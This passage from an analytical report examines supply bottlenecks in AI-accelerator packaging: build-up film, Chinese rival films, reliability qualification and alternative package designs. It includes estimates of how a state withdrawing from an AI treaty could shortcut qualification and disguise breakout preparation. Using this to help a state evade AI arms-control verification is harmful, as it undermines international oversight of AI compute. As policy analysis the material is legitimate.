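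Goldman's forecast gap for finished substrates in 2027 and 2028 is well above the estimates for cloth, which supports Wu's view for those years. If cloth were the only limit, the two gaps should be similar. The comparison is rough, because substrate makers probably estimate their need for cloth from the production lines they expect to have, and those may be too few to meet demand.

Timing explains much of the disagreement. Materials limit output from existing production lines, while the wait for machines delays new ones. Nittobo's extra cloth should start to arrive in 2027, but a machine with a 30-month lead time ordered in October 2026 would not arrive until April 2029. If Nittobo keeps to its schedule, cloth is likely to be the tighter limit through 2027 and machines from 2028.

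An input's scarcity on the market is a poor guide to how much damage an embargo on it would do. Machines may become the industry's scarcest input, but a state with working production lines could do without new machines. Although cloth is scarce now, one shipping container of cores, which already contain the cloth, could supply a million accelerators. Film is easier to buy than cloth, but it spoils sooner and is harder to substitute, so an embargo on film would probably do more damage to a state that makes its own substrates.

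The table compares the inputs. Its replacement times and storage lives are rough estimates. Replacement time is how long it takes to switch to another maker's product of similar quality.

| Input | Suppliers for AI-grade boards | Main countries | Time to expand | Time to replace | Does a stock keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build-up film | One with about 95% | Japan | 50% more by 2030, sooner with extra shifts | Over a year, unless the factory has already approved a rival | Months, perhaps longer in cold storage |
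| Low-expansion glass cloth | One with 70–90%, a few rivals | Japan, Taiwan, China | About 2 years | About a year | A year or more |
| Core laminate | About five | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 1–2 years, if cloth is available | 6–12 months | Years |
| Copper foil | Several | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, China | 1–2 years | Months | Months, longer on a finished core |
| Plating chemicals | Several | Germany, Japan, United States | Months | Months | Up to about a year |
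| Laser drills | Two main makers, several others | Japan, United States, China | Up to 30 months for the slowest machines | 6–12 months | Yes, for a decade or more |
| Vacuum laminators | Two main makers, one or more rivals | Japan, Taiwan | Deliveries run to 2031 | 6–12 months | Yes, for a decade or more |
| Exposure tools | About five | Japan, Israel, China | Probably 6–12 months | 6–12 months | Yes, for a decade or more |
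| Plating lines | Several | Germany, Japan, China | Probably 6–12 months | 6–12 months | Yes, for a decade or more |

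## Replacing the film: rival materials and how they are qualified

At least ten companies besides Ajinomoto make build-up film or are developing one, so a state that lost access to Ajinomoto's film would not have to invent a substitute. It would need a film that its own factories could make into large substrates at a tolerable yield, and a quick way to find out whether those substrates last.

### Rivals in Japan and Taiwan

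Two of the rivals are Japanese: Sekisui Chemical, which makes plastics and resins, and Taiyo Ink, which is best known for solder mask. A Chinese brokerage report, Shenwan Hongyuan's *护航国产算力，锐利涨价品种* (2026), lists both among the companies that are trying to enter the market or make small quantities. They would be of little use to a state under a Japanese embargo, because a government that stopped Ajinomoto's exports would be unlikely to allow theirs.

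The brokerage also lists WaferChem, a Taiwanese company that could keep selling if Taiwan stayed out of the embargo. WaferChem already seems to be helping a Chinese competitor, Hongchang Electronics. Tom's Hardware reports that Hongchang developed its GBF film with Taiwan's Jinghua Technology, and Jinghua is the Mandarin reading of WaferChem's Chinese name.

### Huazheng's CBF

Most of the new entrants are in mainland China. Shenwan Hongyuan lists six, including the laminate maker Shengyi Technology, and Hongchang is a seventh. Huazheng New Material (华正新材), a laminate maker in Hangzhou with 2025 sales of 4.4 billion yuan (about $610 million), has probably come furthest. It began developing its film, CBF, in 2022 with a research institute in Shenzhen.

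Tom's Hardware, relying on Chinese media, reports that Huazheng's first CBF line can make 3 million m² of film a year and is running at full capacity, with a yield above 85%. A second line is due to double that capacity at the end of 2026. It also reports that CBF has passed reliability tests inside Huawei's Ascend AI systems and that the substrate makers Shennan Circuits and Fastprint are validating it.

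Huazheng's own documents are more cautious. 华正新材's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), a summary of its annual report, describes CBF as a focus of recent research that could be used in packages for processors, power chips and phone-camera motors. It gives output and sales for laminate, heat-conducting materials and composites but not for CBF. 华正新材's *2026年度向特定对象发行A股股票募集说明书* (2026), published in July 2026, is a prospectus for raising 1.2 billion yuan, of which 1 billion would go to a laminate factory and the rest to working capital. The company's directors are legally responsible for the prospectus's contents, so its cautious wording deserves more weight than the press figures.

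Huazheng's revenue is a rough check on how much film it sells. At Ajinomoto's average price of about $34 (240 yuan) per m², the line's full capacity of 3 million m² would bring in 720 million yuan a year. But by Shenwan Hongyuan's breakdown, laminate, heat-conducting materials and composites made up 96.4% of Huazheng's revenue in 2025, which leaves 157 million yuan for everything else, including a film for battery casings. Even if all of that came from CBF, it would equal only about 650,000 m² at Ajinomoto's price, a fifth of capacity. Huazheng may sell its film for far less, record some of it under laminate, or have filled the line only in 2026.

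The press figures also conflict. Tom's Hardware puts China's self-sufficiency in build-up film below 5%. If 3 million m² were less than 5% of Chinese demand, China would need more than 60 million m² a year, but Ajinomoto makes only about 24 million for the whole world. The 5% figure probably dates from before the line reached full capacity, unless the line is still running below it.

If only a tenth of the line's output were good enough for accelerators, that tenth would still cover about 2.3 million Blackwell-size boards a year. The rest could go into power chips and camera motors, which use small, simple boards, so running the line at full capacity would not prove that CBF works in a large package.

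Validation has taken years. *CBF 材料阶段性突破，CCL 周期修复可期* (2023), another Chinese brokerage report, cites Huazheng's 2022 annual report as saying that CBF was already in validation at substrate makers, packaging companies and chip designers, and that progress was good. According to Shenwan Hongyuan's summary of the company's report for the first half of 2025, Huazheng had a series of CBF products for AI chips and was still validating them at the main Chinese substrate makers. By April 2026 its Hangzhou plant could deliver batch orders, but two substrate makers were still testing the film in August. Some of these trials may be of newer versions of CBF, and Huazheng may already sell older ones.

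### Newface and Hongchang

Shenzhen Newface makes a film called NBF. Lotus Holdings, a Chinese producer of monosodium glutamate, bought 51% of the company in April 2026 for about 103 million yuan, which values all of Newface at roughly $28 million. That is very little for a company that could replace a near-monopoly, so neither side seems to have expected large sales soon.

Tom's Hardware reports that Newface has qualified its film for all products with fewer than nine build-up layers. Films for nine to eleven layers are in development, and Taiwanese substrate makers are validating them. How much the qualified film covers depends on whether Newface counts the layers on one side of the core or on both. If it counts one side, the film already covers boards with eight layers per side, more than the seven of a Blackwell board. If it counts both, the limit is four per side, which is less than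 an Intel PC processor needs. Makers build both sides together, so a total would be even, and "nine" and "eleven" make more sense as counts per side. Even then, the layer count alone is not enough to tell how large a board Newface's customers can make.

Hongchang's GBF is at an earlier stage. A leading Chinese packaging company has validated it, and Hongchang was making small trial volumes in August and planned larger production for the fourth quarter. A packaging company's approval is useful but does not replace trials at a substrate factory, where the film has to survive lamination, drilling and plating.

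Chinese film makers still import some of their resins and spherical silica filler, so an embargo could extend to those. But the quantities are small. Film for a million Blackwell boards, at an average thickness of 30 µm, contains about 4 cubic metres of resin and silica weighing roughly 7 tonnes, most of it silica. Silica does not spoil if it stays dry, so a state could store years' worth in a warehouse, though the resins would not keep as long.

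### From a laboratory sample to a test package

To begin qualification, the film maker tests a cured sheet of film for the properties in Ajinomoto's brochure, such as thermal expansion and signal loss. The maker also measures how much water the film absorbs and how firmly copper sticks to it. These tests take days or weeks for each recipe. Good results are necessary but not sufficient, because the test sheet has no wiring to fill and no layers above it.

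The substrate maker then laminates the film onto panels with copper patterns and drills rows of test vias. Engineers examine cross-sections of the panels under a microscope for voids, uneven thickness, misshapen holes and leftover resin. If the film flows or drills badly, the film maker changes the recipe and starts again.

The factory then tunes the pre-cure temperature, the time in the desmear baths and the copper plating chemistry, and changing one often means readjusting the others. With the factory times assumed earlier, a trial board with two layers per side takes 27 days and a 10-X-10 board takes 51. Engineers therefore tune on thin boards, but some problems appear only on thick ones, because the inner film keeps shrinking and hardening while the factory adds the other layers.

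When the boards look good, a packaging company mounts test dies on them. These dies usually contain simple wiring instead of a processor, and this wiring connects with the board's to form long chains through thousands of solder bumps and vias. A crack anywhere in a chain raises its resistance. The packaging company also heats some packages to soldering temperature and measures how far they bend.

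### The reliability tests

The test packages then go into heated chambers that simulate years of use in weeks. Tom's Hardware lists thermal cycling, damp-heat ageing and electrical testing as the main parts of this stage. The table shows common test conditions from JEDEC, an American standards body for the chip industry, whose general qualification plan is JESD47. Chip designers often add their own requirements.

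| Test (JEDEC method) | Conditions | Time in the chamber | Failures it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconditioning (A113) | 24 hours at 125°C, 192 hours at 30°C and 60% humidity, three passes through a solder oven | About 10 days | Delamination during assembly |
| Temperature cycling (A104) | 700 cycles from −55 to 125°C | 15 days at two cycles an hour | Cracked vias and solder joints, delamination |
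| Temperature cycling, milder version (A104) | 2,300 cycles from 0 to 100°C | 48 days at two cycles an hour | The same, in large packages that the harsher range would damage unrealistically |
| Humid heat under voltage, fast (A110) | 130°C and 85% humidity for 96 hours, or 110°C for 264 hours | 4 or 11 days | Shorts between traces, corrosion |
| Humid heat under voltage, slow (A101) | 85°C and 85% humidity for 1,000 hours | 42 days | The same |
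| High-temperature storage (A103) | 150°C for 1,000 hours | 42 days | Brittle resin, weak joints |

Before the cycling and humidity tests, packages go through preconditioning, which imitates storage in damp air followed by soldering. The other tests run at the same time on different packages. A test programme that uses the slow humidity test therefore takes at least 52 days. With the fast humidity test it takes 42, because high-temperature storage then takes the longest. Large packages heat up slowly, and if a chamber completes only one cycle an hour, the milder cycling test alone takes 96 days.

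The usual plan puts 25 packages from each of three production lots through each test and allows no failures. If all 75 pass, the true failure rate under the test conditions is below about 3%, with 90% confidence. Using three lots also guards against judging the film by one unusually good batch.

If the tests succeed, the chip designer usually builds working accelerators on the new boards, runs them for some weeks and compares them with the existing product. It then approves the film from one plant for use in one package at one substrate factory. Another substrate factory has to repeat much of the work, which is why Shennan and Fastprint are each validating CBF. After approval, output rises over several months as the factory improves its yield.

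### Where the time goes

Reliability qualification takes one to three years, according to Tom's Hardware, often longer than developing the film itself. The tests in the table take up only a small part of that time. One full round takes about 124 days: 51 to build the boards, about 21 to assemble the packages (an assumption) and 52 in the chambers. The next table divides up a one-year and a three-year qualification, assuming the short one needs one repeat round and the long one needs two.

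| | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber time, first round | 52 days (14%) | 52 days (5%) |
| Building and assembling, first round | 72 days (20%) | 72 days (7%) |
| Repeat rounds | 124 days (34%) | 248 days (23%) |
| Redesign, queueing and waiting for the customer | 117 days (32%) | 723 days (66%) |

The number of repeats is a guess, but a different guess would not change the first two rows much. The minimum chamber time is about two months, or three to four if the package needs the slow version of the cycling test. The rest of the time depends on how often the boards fail, how long the factory waits for a slot on a busy line, and when the customer has a new product to put the film in. Chip designers seldom change the film in a product they already sell, so a film that misses one generation may wait a year or more for the next.

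Related materials have taken about as long. Huazheng started validating a low-expansion laminate for large AI chips with its main Chinese customers in 2023 and received its first small orders in 2025, according to Shenwan Hongyuan. The chairman of Qualipoly, a Taiwanese maker of laminate resins, told investors in November that going from joint development to completed validation often takes four to five years, according to 聯合新聞網's *國精化法說會／M8、M9樹脂進入放量期 明年電子化學品拚突破四成* (2026). His figure includes development work, and he had reason to stress how long the process takes because he was denying a rumour that customers were replacing such materials.

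### Patents, know-how and approval

Shenwan Hongyuan attributes Ajinomoto's dominance to technology accumulated since the 1990s, to patents, and to early approval by Intel and other large customers. Patents last about 20 years, so those on the film that a chipmaker first used in 1999 have expired. Newer grades such as GL are probably still protected, but a government that has just left a treaty on AI could let its factories infringe those patents. Ajinomoto could then sue over boards sold abroad, but the state would be using its boards at home.

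Mitsubishi Gas Chemical's patents on BT resin, the material in most memory and phone substrates, have expired, and other companies now make the resin. Three Japanese firms still hold over 90% of the market and the newcomers' quality is lower, according to Shenwan Hongyuan, which cites a market research firm for the share. Know-how and established customers mattered more than patents in this case.

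Tom's Hardware writes that CBF avoids Ajinomoto's patents by using a modified epoxy with spherical silica. But Ajinomoto's standard films are also epoxy with silica, so any difference must be in something more specific, such as the hardener or the coating on the silica particles.

The know-how is harder to replace because it concerns consistency. The film maker has to spread the particles evenly through the varnish, without clumps, and coat hundreds of metres of carrier sheet without pinholes. As with other defects, faults in the film ruin a larger share of large boards. If a film had five randomly scattered faults per square metre, each bad enough to ruin a board, 92% of Intel PC boards, with 0.016 m² of film each, would have no faults. The figure would be 66% for Blackwell boards, with 0.084 m² each, and 35% for Rubin Ultra boards, with 0.21 m² each. With one fault per square metre, the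 figures would be 98%, 92% and 81%.

This may be why, as Tom's Hardware reports, China has no equivalent of the films with the highest layer counts used under flagship accelerators, although several Chinese companies have a working film. It also means that a film mass-produced for camera motors has passed a much easier test than it would face in an accelerator board.

Customer approval is a strong barrier in normal times because film is so cheap that the savings from switching don't justify the risk. An embargo would immediately remove that obstacle, so past qualification times overstate how long a determined state would need, though perhaps not by much in China's case. Chinese companies have had good reason to want a domestic film since 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and CBF was still in validation four years later. But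 they could still buy Ajinomoto's film during those years, so none of their factories depended on CBF passing validation.

### What a state in a hurry could skip

A government that ordered its factories to switch films could skip the customer's product schedule and most of the queueing, which together make up the largest part of a three-year qualification. It could give the new film priority in every queue and accept a lower yield, but it would still have to build the boards.

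The reliability tests can be shorter because they allow for more wear than a two-year race would cause. Fatigue life in solder falls roughly with the square of the temperature swing, and in harder metals with a higher power. Under the square rule, one test cycle of 180 degrees does as much damage as 13 swings of 50 degrees in a data centre, so 700 cycles represent about 9,100 such swings, or 12 a day for two years. If the state expected four swings a day, it would need only 225 cycles, which take less than five days. If all 75 packages passed, that would show that fewer than about 3% should fail from fatigue within two years. A test of 25 packages could rule out only failure rates above about 9%.

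The 96-hour version of the humidity test would probably be enough, since data centres control humidity and a hot chip keeps its package dry. The high-temperature storage test is harder to shorten, because raising the temperature much above 150°C brings the film close to its glass transition and causes damage that would not occur in use. A state could start production before the storage test finishes.

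An emergency schedule for a factory that has never used the film might look like this, with the same assumptions about factory time:

- Laboratory measurements and drilling trials: 30 days.
- Two tuning runs on boards with four layers per side: 66 days.
- One run of full 10-X-10 boards: 51 days.
- Assembly of test packages: 21 days.
- Preconditioning, short tests and inspection: 20 days.

The total is 188 days, or about six months, and every failed run of full boards would add three months. A factory that had already tuned its process for the film could start with the full boards and finish in about three months. Both estimates assume that the film is ready and the factory has free machines, and they cover only the time to a usable board at an uncertain yield. Ordinary replacement with a product of similar quality would still take over a year.

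The factory could save more time by making production boards while the test packages are being assembled and tested. It would lose those boards if the tests failed, but a board costs far less than the dies and memory that go on top. Mounting scarce dies before the results arrive would be dangerous. Passing the bare boards through a solder oven two or three times before mounting the dies is a cheap precaution, because many of the weakest boards will split in the oven.

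A state could also stretch a stock of Ajinomoto's film by using it only in the layers that carry high-speed signals. These may be only a few of a board's layers, and the others, which carry power or ground, tolerate a film with higher loss. If a 14-layer board needed Ajinomoto's film in only four layers, the stock would last three and a half times as long. But the factory would have to tune its drilling and baths for two materials in one board, and matching layers on opposite sides would need the same film to keep the board flat.

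All of this work could also happen before withdrawal. The published treaty proposals would not stop a substrate maker from qualifying a second film, and commercial customers have good reasons to want one. China's factories are already qualifying second films. Other governments might notice a factory approving domestic film for accelerator boards, but they would struggle to tell preparation for a breakout from ordinary caution about relying on a sole supplier.

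### What the shortcuts would cost

Shorter trials would let through three kinds of defect, one of which is a cracked via. The film expands more than the copper each time the package heats up, which slowly pulls the via away from its pad. Resin left at the bottom of the hole makes this more likely. The crack may open only when the package is hot, so a machine can fail under load and then work when a technician tests it cold.

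In delamination, the film separates from the copper or from the next layer. This often happens during soldering, and the dies and memory are then lost before the accelerator has ever run. Film that sticks just well enough to survive soldering can come loose months later.

Shorts develop when moisture and voltage drive copper ions through the film from one trace to another. On a board with traces about 10 µm apart, a thin thread of copper is enough to connect them. A short in a power layer can carry a large current and burn the package.

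The table shows the losses from such failures in a cluster of 100,000 accelerators over two years, at a constant failure rate and with no replacement of failed packages. It includes only the extra failures caused by the film. The training rows are for a single job running on the whole cluster. Each failure stops the job for ten minutes while the operators remove the faulty machine and restart from the last saved state.

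| Annual package failures | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators still working after two years | 96% | 90% | 81% |
| Average number working over the two years | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Servers of eight accelerators with no failure in two years | 72% | 44% | 19% |
| Failures per day at the start | 5.5 | 14 | 27 |
| Training time lost to restarts at the start | 4% | 10% | 19% |
| Total computing lost, in months of full output | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.1 |

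In the worst case, the cluster loses 2.4 months of output to dead accelerators alone, and more to restarts. If each restart took half an hour instead of ten minutes, a 10% annual failure rate would at first waste more than half of the training time. The operators could reduce this by splitting the cluster into several jobs or keeping spare machines running. They would also have to move working accelerators between servers, since after two years at that failure rate, four out of five servers with eight accelerators each would have at least one dead package.

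The bottom row also gives the break-even point for a state with a fixed deadline two years away. Starting at once with poor packages is better than waiting for perfect ones if the wait would be longer than the loss shown. The state would therefore gain by skipping any testing that took more than about six weeks if the failure rate were 2%, or more than six months if it were 10%. A state would usually do better with the emergency schedule, even if 5% of its packages failed each year, because that schedule takes about six months and a full qualification takes one to three years.

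Assuming a constant failure rate makes the emergency schedule look somewhat safer than it is, because fatigue cracks become more common with age. If the film had a hidden weakness, packages could fail in large numbers in their second year, after the state had built its whole cluster with them. To limit that risk, the state could keep a few hundred packages in the test chambers while the cluster ran, and change the process for later batches if those packages began to crack.

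## Packages that need less build-up film

A state that lost its supply of build-up film could also change the package. A simpler package helps mainly because it tolerates a worse film, and a few designs use no film at all. Using less film matters little by itself, because the film for a million accelerators takes up less than half a shipping container.

Chip companies can change a package without changing the silicon inside it. Huawei's Kunpeng 920, a server processor launched in 2019, came in two packages that held the same dies but were made in different countries with different technologies, according to TechInsights' *Kunpeng 920 Huawei SROCV120 And ROCV135CS Advanced Packaging Quick Look Analysis*. Changing the chip takes much longer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculates that Huawei needed at least two years to redesign its Ascend accelerator and have it made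 in China after the United States cut the company off from TSMC in 2020.

### Smaller packages

Nvidia's Blackwell has two processor dies on a board of about 80 by 75 mm with 14 layers. If each package held one die, the board could shrink to roughly the size of the older Hopper's, which is 55 mm per side with 12 layers. At the five film faults per square metre assumed earlier, 83% of the smaller boards would have no faults, compared with 66% of the Blackwell boards.

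Putting dies in separate packages slows communication between them. Two dies in one package exchange data over thousands of short wires in the interposer. Between packages, the same data has to cross the substrate, the circuit board and usually a cable and a switch, over far fewer connections and with more energy per bit. Each die still computes as fast as before, but a large training job spends more time waiting for data.

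Single-die accelerators such as Hopper and Huawei's Ascend 910B have shipped in volume. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, estimate that TSMC supplied enough dies for 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of its two-die successor, the 910C, across 2024 and 2025.

Nvidia seems to have made a similar retreat for other reasons. It reportedly dropped its four-die package over manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Unnamed sources say that the interposer bent in several directions and the wiring peeled away (Ohara, 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin Ultra開発中止の真相*). The first prototype failed in early 2026, Nvidia and TSMC revised the design, and the second prototype failed too. Nvidia now plans to link eight racks of 72 two-die packages with a second tier of switches and optical cables. If the reports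 are right, the Rubin Ultra board sizes given earlier are for a cancelled product.

A state that already makes a single-die package could switch production to it immediately. Otherwise it would need a new interposer, a new substrate and new server boards. An emergency schedule might allow 60 days for design, 60 to make interposers and substrates in parallel, 21 for assembly and 20 for shortened tests, or a little over five months in all. This assumes that the die works on its own and that the first prototype succeeds, although Nvidia's did not.

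### Huawei's Ascend 910C

In the 910C, each of the two dies reportedly sits with its memory on its own silicon interposer, and the organic substrate connects the two. TrendForce attributes this description to the analyst Lennart Heim. Huawei's paper on its 384-accelerator system, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), confirms that the package has two identical, linked dies and eight memory stacks, but does not mention the interposers. TechInsights (2025) has taken a 910C apart but released the results only to subscribers.

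This layout clearly saves interposer area. A die of about 665 mm² and four memory stacks of about 85 mm² each, the sizes TrendForce gives, need an interposer of roughly 1,000 mm², while a shared interposer would have to be twice as large. Smaller interposers are easier to make and bend less. Tom's Hardware argues that the layout also makes Huawei less dependent on boards with many layers of film, but this is doubtful because the substrate has to carry the traffic between the dies on top of everything else. Tom's Hardware also reports that Chinese makers of build-up film treat Ascend as their main target for qualification, which would make little sense if Ascend hardly needed film.

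The layout reduces the bandwidth between the dies. BestHub's *Inside Huawei's Ascend 910C AI Chip*, a blog post, puts it at 10 to 20 times lower than with Nvidia's packaging. The post gives no source for this estimate, but a large gap is plausible because substrate wires are much coarser than interposer wires.

The 910C has shipped in volume. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend accelerators of all types in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, of which about 430,000 will be 910Cs. Most of the rest will be the newer Ascend 950, which has two dies of about 400 mm². Epoch AI attributes the smaller dies to the low yields of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, so film does not explain the resulting smaller package.

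Weaker chips use more film for the same computing power. A 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's performance, according to Patel and colleagues. Even if its board were no larger than Hopper's, three 910Cs would contain 0.11 m² of film, against 0.084 m² for one Blackwell. The Ascend 950 is further behind, with 2 petaflops of low-precision arithmetic against 13.5 for Nvidia's B300. Matching one B300 would take almost seven Ascend 950s and, if their boards were also the size of Hopper's, about three times as much film.

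Even if all 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 had boards as large as Blackwell's, they would use only about 200,000 m² of film. That is three days of Ajinomoto's output, or less than a month of the capacity claimed for Huazheng's first line. Huawei therefore has little need to use less film if a domestic film works in its boards. Cambricon, Biren, Moore Threads and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head use conventional FC-BGA packages, and Tom's Hardware considers them directly exposed to a cut-off in film supply.

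### A few large packages or many small ones

Suppose a state has 400,000 identical processor dies and can put four, two or one in each package. The total computing power is the same in each case. The boards have the dimensions used earlier for Rubin Ultra, Blackwell and Hopper, respectively. The board yield is 80% for the two-die package, and the yields for the other two are calculated from the same defect density.

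The network's switch chips sit on substrates too. In the rack that Ohara describes, 18 switches connect 72 packages. The comparison assumes that every package has 18 links, one to each switch, and that every switch has 72 ports and a board like Hopper's. It also requires groups of 144 dies in which any die can reach any other at full speed, as in a rack of Blackwells. Either 36 four-die packages or 72 two-die packages can share one tier of switches. A group of 144 single-die packages is too large for one tier and needs a second, which triples the number of switches per package.

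| | Four dies per package | Two dies | One die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 155 × 75 mm, 18 layers | 80 × 75 mm, 14 layers | 55 × 55 mm, 12 layers |
| Packages | 100,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Board yield | 57% | 80% | 91% |
| Build-up passes for accelerator boards | 87,000 | 49,000 | 33,000 |
| Film for accelerator boards (m²) | 46,000 | 26,000 | 17,000 |
| Links from packages to switches | 1.8 million | 3.6 million | 7.2 million |
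| Switch chips | 25,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| Build-up passes including switches | 89,000 | 53,000 | 57,000 |
| Film including switches (m²) | 47,000 | 28,000 | 30,000 |

Going from four dies per package to two saves about 40% of the film and the passes, even with the extra switches. Going from two to one saves a third on the accelerator boards, but the extra switches cancel the saving. If the state gave each single-die package only nine links, it would need 150,000 switches and about 24,000 m² of film, 15% less than with two-die packages. Each die would keep its network bandwidth but lose the fast link to its partner die.

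Huawei's system uses many small packages. Zuo and colleagues describe 48 servers with seven switch chips each and another 112 switch chips in separate racks, a total of 448 for 384 accelerators. This is a higher ratio than the table assumes. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server. Patel and colleagues report that the network needs 6,912 optical transceivers, and that the system draws 4.1 times the power of Nvidia's 72-package rack for less than twice the computing power.

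More links also lead to more failures. ServeTheHome's *Huawei Presents UB Mesh Interconnect for Large AI Supernodes at Hot Chips* explains that some servers in a cluster this large are certain to fail, so the system has to keep working without them. A state could avoid the second tier of switches by accepting smaller groups, but the largest models would then train more slowly.

The film areas are too small to affect the choice of package. Line time could matter more to a state with few substrate factories, and is a reason to choose two-die packages over four-die ones. Single-die packages would mainly suit a state whose film had too many faults for larger boards.

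### Glass-filled laminate

Before build-up film, makers insulated fine wiring with prepreg, the resin-soaked glass cloth also used in cores, and they still do in phone circuit boards and many memory packages. The factory presses a sheet of prepreg and a thin copper foil onto the board, drills it with a laser and plates the wiring. These steps resemble those for film, but the laser has to cut through glass as well as resin, and the foil leaves a thicker seed layer to etch away. The copper wires in production are therefore often around 25 µm wide with 25 µm gaps, compared with 9 µm wide and 12 µm gaps on film.

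At those widths a trace takes up 50 µm instead of 21, so a layer holds less than half as many traces. If four of a Blackwell board's 14 layers carry signals, those four would become ten, for a total of 20. The wiring directly under the interposer is a harder problem. Solder bumps 130 µm apart on pads 80 µm wide leave a 50 µm gap between pads. A 9 µm trace fits through that gap with enough room on both sides, but a 25 µm trace does not. The designer would have to space the bumps more widely, which requires a new interposer, or keep film in the top layers.

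The glass cloth also disturbs fast signals. Glass has a higher dielectric constant than resin, so a trace that runs above a bundle of fibres carries its signal more slowly than one between bundles. Signals that should arrive together on two traces can then arrive at different times. Resin-coated copper avoids this because it has no cloth. The Japanese glass and chemicals company AGC is developing a version for circuit boards, according to its *Semiconductor-related Business Briefing* (2026).

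Laminate packages ship in enormous numbers, but leading accelerators don't use them. China already makes many of them, so they may be its easiest way to avoid using film. A factory would have to tune its process and test the boards much as it would for a new film, so nine months to a year is a reasonable guess for a first usable design. A mixed board, with film in the signal layers and laminate in the power layers, would lose less performance than an all-laminate one but would still need some film.

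### Ceramic substrates

Large processors used ceramic substrates long before organic ones. In the early 1980s, IBM's mainframes had ceramic modules 90 mm per side with 33 layers, and Intel sold processors in ceramic packages into the late 1990s. Manufacturers print metal paste onto soft sheets of ceramic powder, stack the sheets and fire the stack into a solid block. Alumina, the usual ceramic, is fired at about 1,600°C. Copper would melt at that temperature, so the wiring is tungsten or molybdenum.

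Ceramic is stiff and hardly bends, which would solve the warpage problem, but it is worse than film in most other ways:

- Tungsten has about three times the resistance of copper, which wastes power in a package that draws more than 1,000 amperes.
- Alumina has a dielectric constant of about 9.5, so signals take about 70% longer to cross it than to cross film.
- Printed lines are roughly 100 µm wide, and the stack shrinks by 15% or more in the furnace, so its pads have to allow for large errors.
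- Ceramic expands much less than the circuit board below. Over 80 mm and a temperature rise of 60 degrees, the difference is about 0.05 mm, enough to wear out ordinary solder balls.

Glass-ceramics fire at a lower temperature and allow copper wiring, which removes the first drawback and reduces the second. The interposer could also carry much of the fine wiring, leaving the ceramic to deliver power and spread the connections out. An accelerator built this way would probably work, but its links to other packages would be slower.

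Ceramic packages are still sold for sensors, optical parts and military chips. Kyocera is a leading maker, so Japan could restrict their supply too, but China has its own producers, including Chaozhou Three-Circle. None of them is known to make accelerator-sized boards in volume. A state would have to build up that capacity, which at a rough guess would take one to two years.

### Fan-out packages

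To make a fan-out package, the manufacturer sets bare dies in a disc of moulding resin and builds thin wiring layers directly on them. The insulator is usually a light-sensitive polymer applied as a liquid, so the package needs no build-up film. TSMC has made phone processors for Apple this way since 2016, and those packages go onto the phone's circuit board without a substrate.

Accelerators instead use the same technique to replace the silicon interposer. TSMC's CoWoS-R has an organic interposer of thin wiring layers, and the chip designer Marvell has a similar design with nine routing layers. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC et al., 2026) describes a CoWoS-R test package with four processor dies and eight memory stacks. The organic interposer tolerates warpage better than silicon, although its wiring is coarser.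 The package still needs a substrate with build-up film, because this design replaces only the interposer.

To replace the substrate too, the fan-out layers would have to carry the power and widen the spacing of the connections to match the circuit board. Their copper is often about 5 µm thick, a third as thick as a substrate's, so it would take three fan-out layers to match the resistance of one substrate layer. Tesla's Dojo training computer joined 25 processor dies on a fan-out wafer without a conventional substrate, but Tesla built few of them. A state without an existing design would probably need two years or more to develop such a package. It would also need liquid polymers, and Japanese firms such as Toray and Asahi Kasei are leading suppliers of these.

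Intel's EMIB depends more on build-up film because its silicon bridges sit inside the substrate. Intel has built a test package measuring 240 mm per side, but Ahmad and colleagues saw severe warpage in the sample on display.

### Mounting the interposer on the circuit board

Nvidia has been working on a design called CoWoP, short for chip-on-wafer-on-PCB or chip-on-wafer-on-platform. The packaging company solders the interposer directly onto a reinforced circuit board, with no substrate in between. According to I-Connect007 Magazine (2026), this shortens the connections, reduces signal loss and shifts the work of the substrate to the circuit-board maker.

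The circuit board must then have pads as closely spaced as a substrate's and stay just as flat over a much larger area. Its maker would use a refined form of the plating process used for phone boards. CoWoP removes the substrate but might not remove all the film, which could still be the best insulator for the board's top layers. Repairs become harder because a technician cannot easily replace one failed accelerator on a board that serves as its package.

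CoWoP has not shipped in volume. TrendForce reported in *CoWoP* (2025) that circuit-board makers were sceptical and that securities firms did not expect Rubin Ultra to use it. The next month, Nvidia was checking engineering samples of the boards, according to Wang's *Nvidia's CoWoP PCB architecture targets ABF substrates but faces warpage risk*. Wang reports in *Nvidia narrows CoWoP PCB partners to three amid advanced packaging crunch* that Nvidia had narrowed its board partners to three by March 2026.

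The Chinese company WUS Printed Circuit plans to spend up to $300 million on a project for CoWoP and related plating in Jiangsu province, according to I-Connect007 Magazine. The first phase, about $100 million, covers leased pilot lines, and WUS may cancel the second if the technology misses its targets. Even Nvidia, which can choose among suppliers, has spent more than a year on CoWoP without reaching production. A withdrawing state that started from nothing could expect to take at least two years, though China would have a head start if WUS succeeds.

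### Wafer-scale processors

The American company Cerebras makes each processor from a whole wafer instead of cutting the wafer into separate dies. It wires the neighbouring circuits together on the silicon and connects the wafer to a circuit board through a flexible layer, with no organic substrate. Its third-generation processor, launched in 2024, has an area of 46,225 mm², equal to that of 56 Blackwell dies.

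The design also needs no high-bandwidth memory, which would help a state under a memory embargo. It keeps data in 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer. Communication across the wafer is very fast, but large models do not fit on one wafer. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, would need 16 wafers at one byte per parameter. Systems with external memory can store more, but they must stream the parameters to the wafer.

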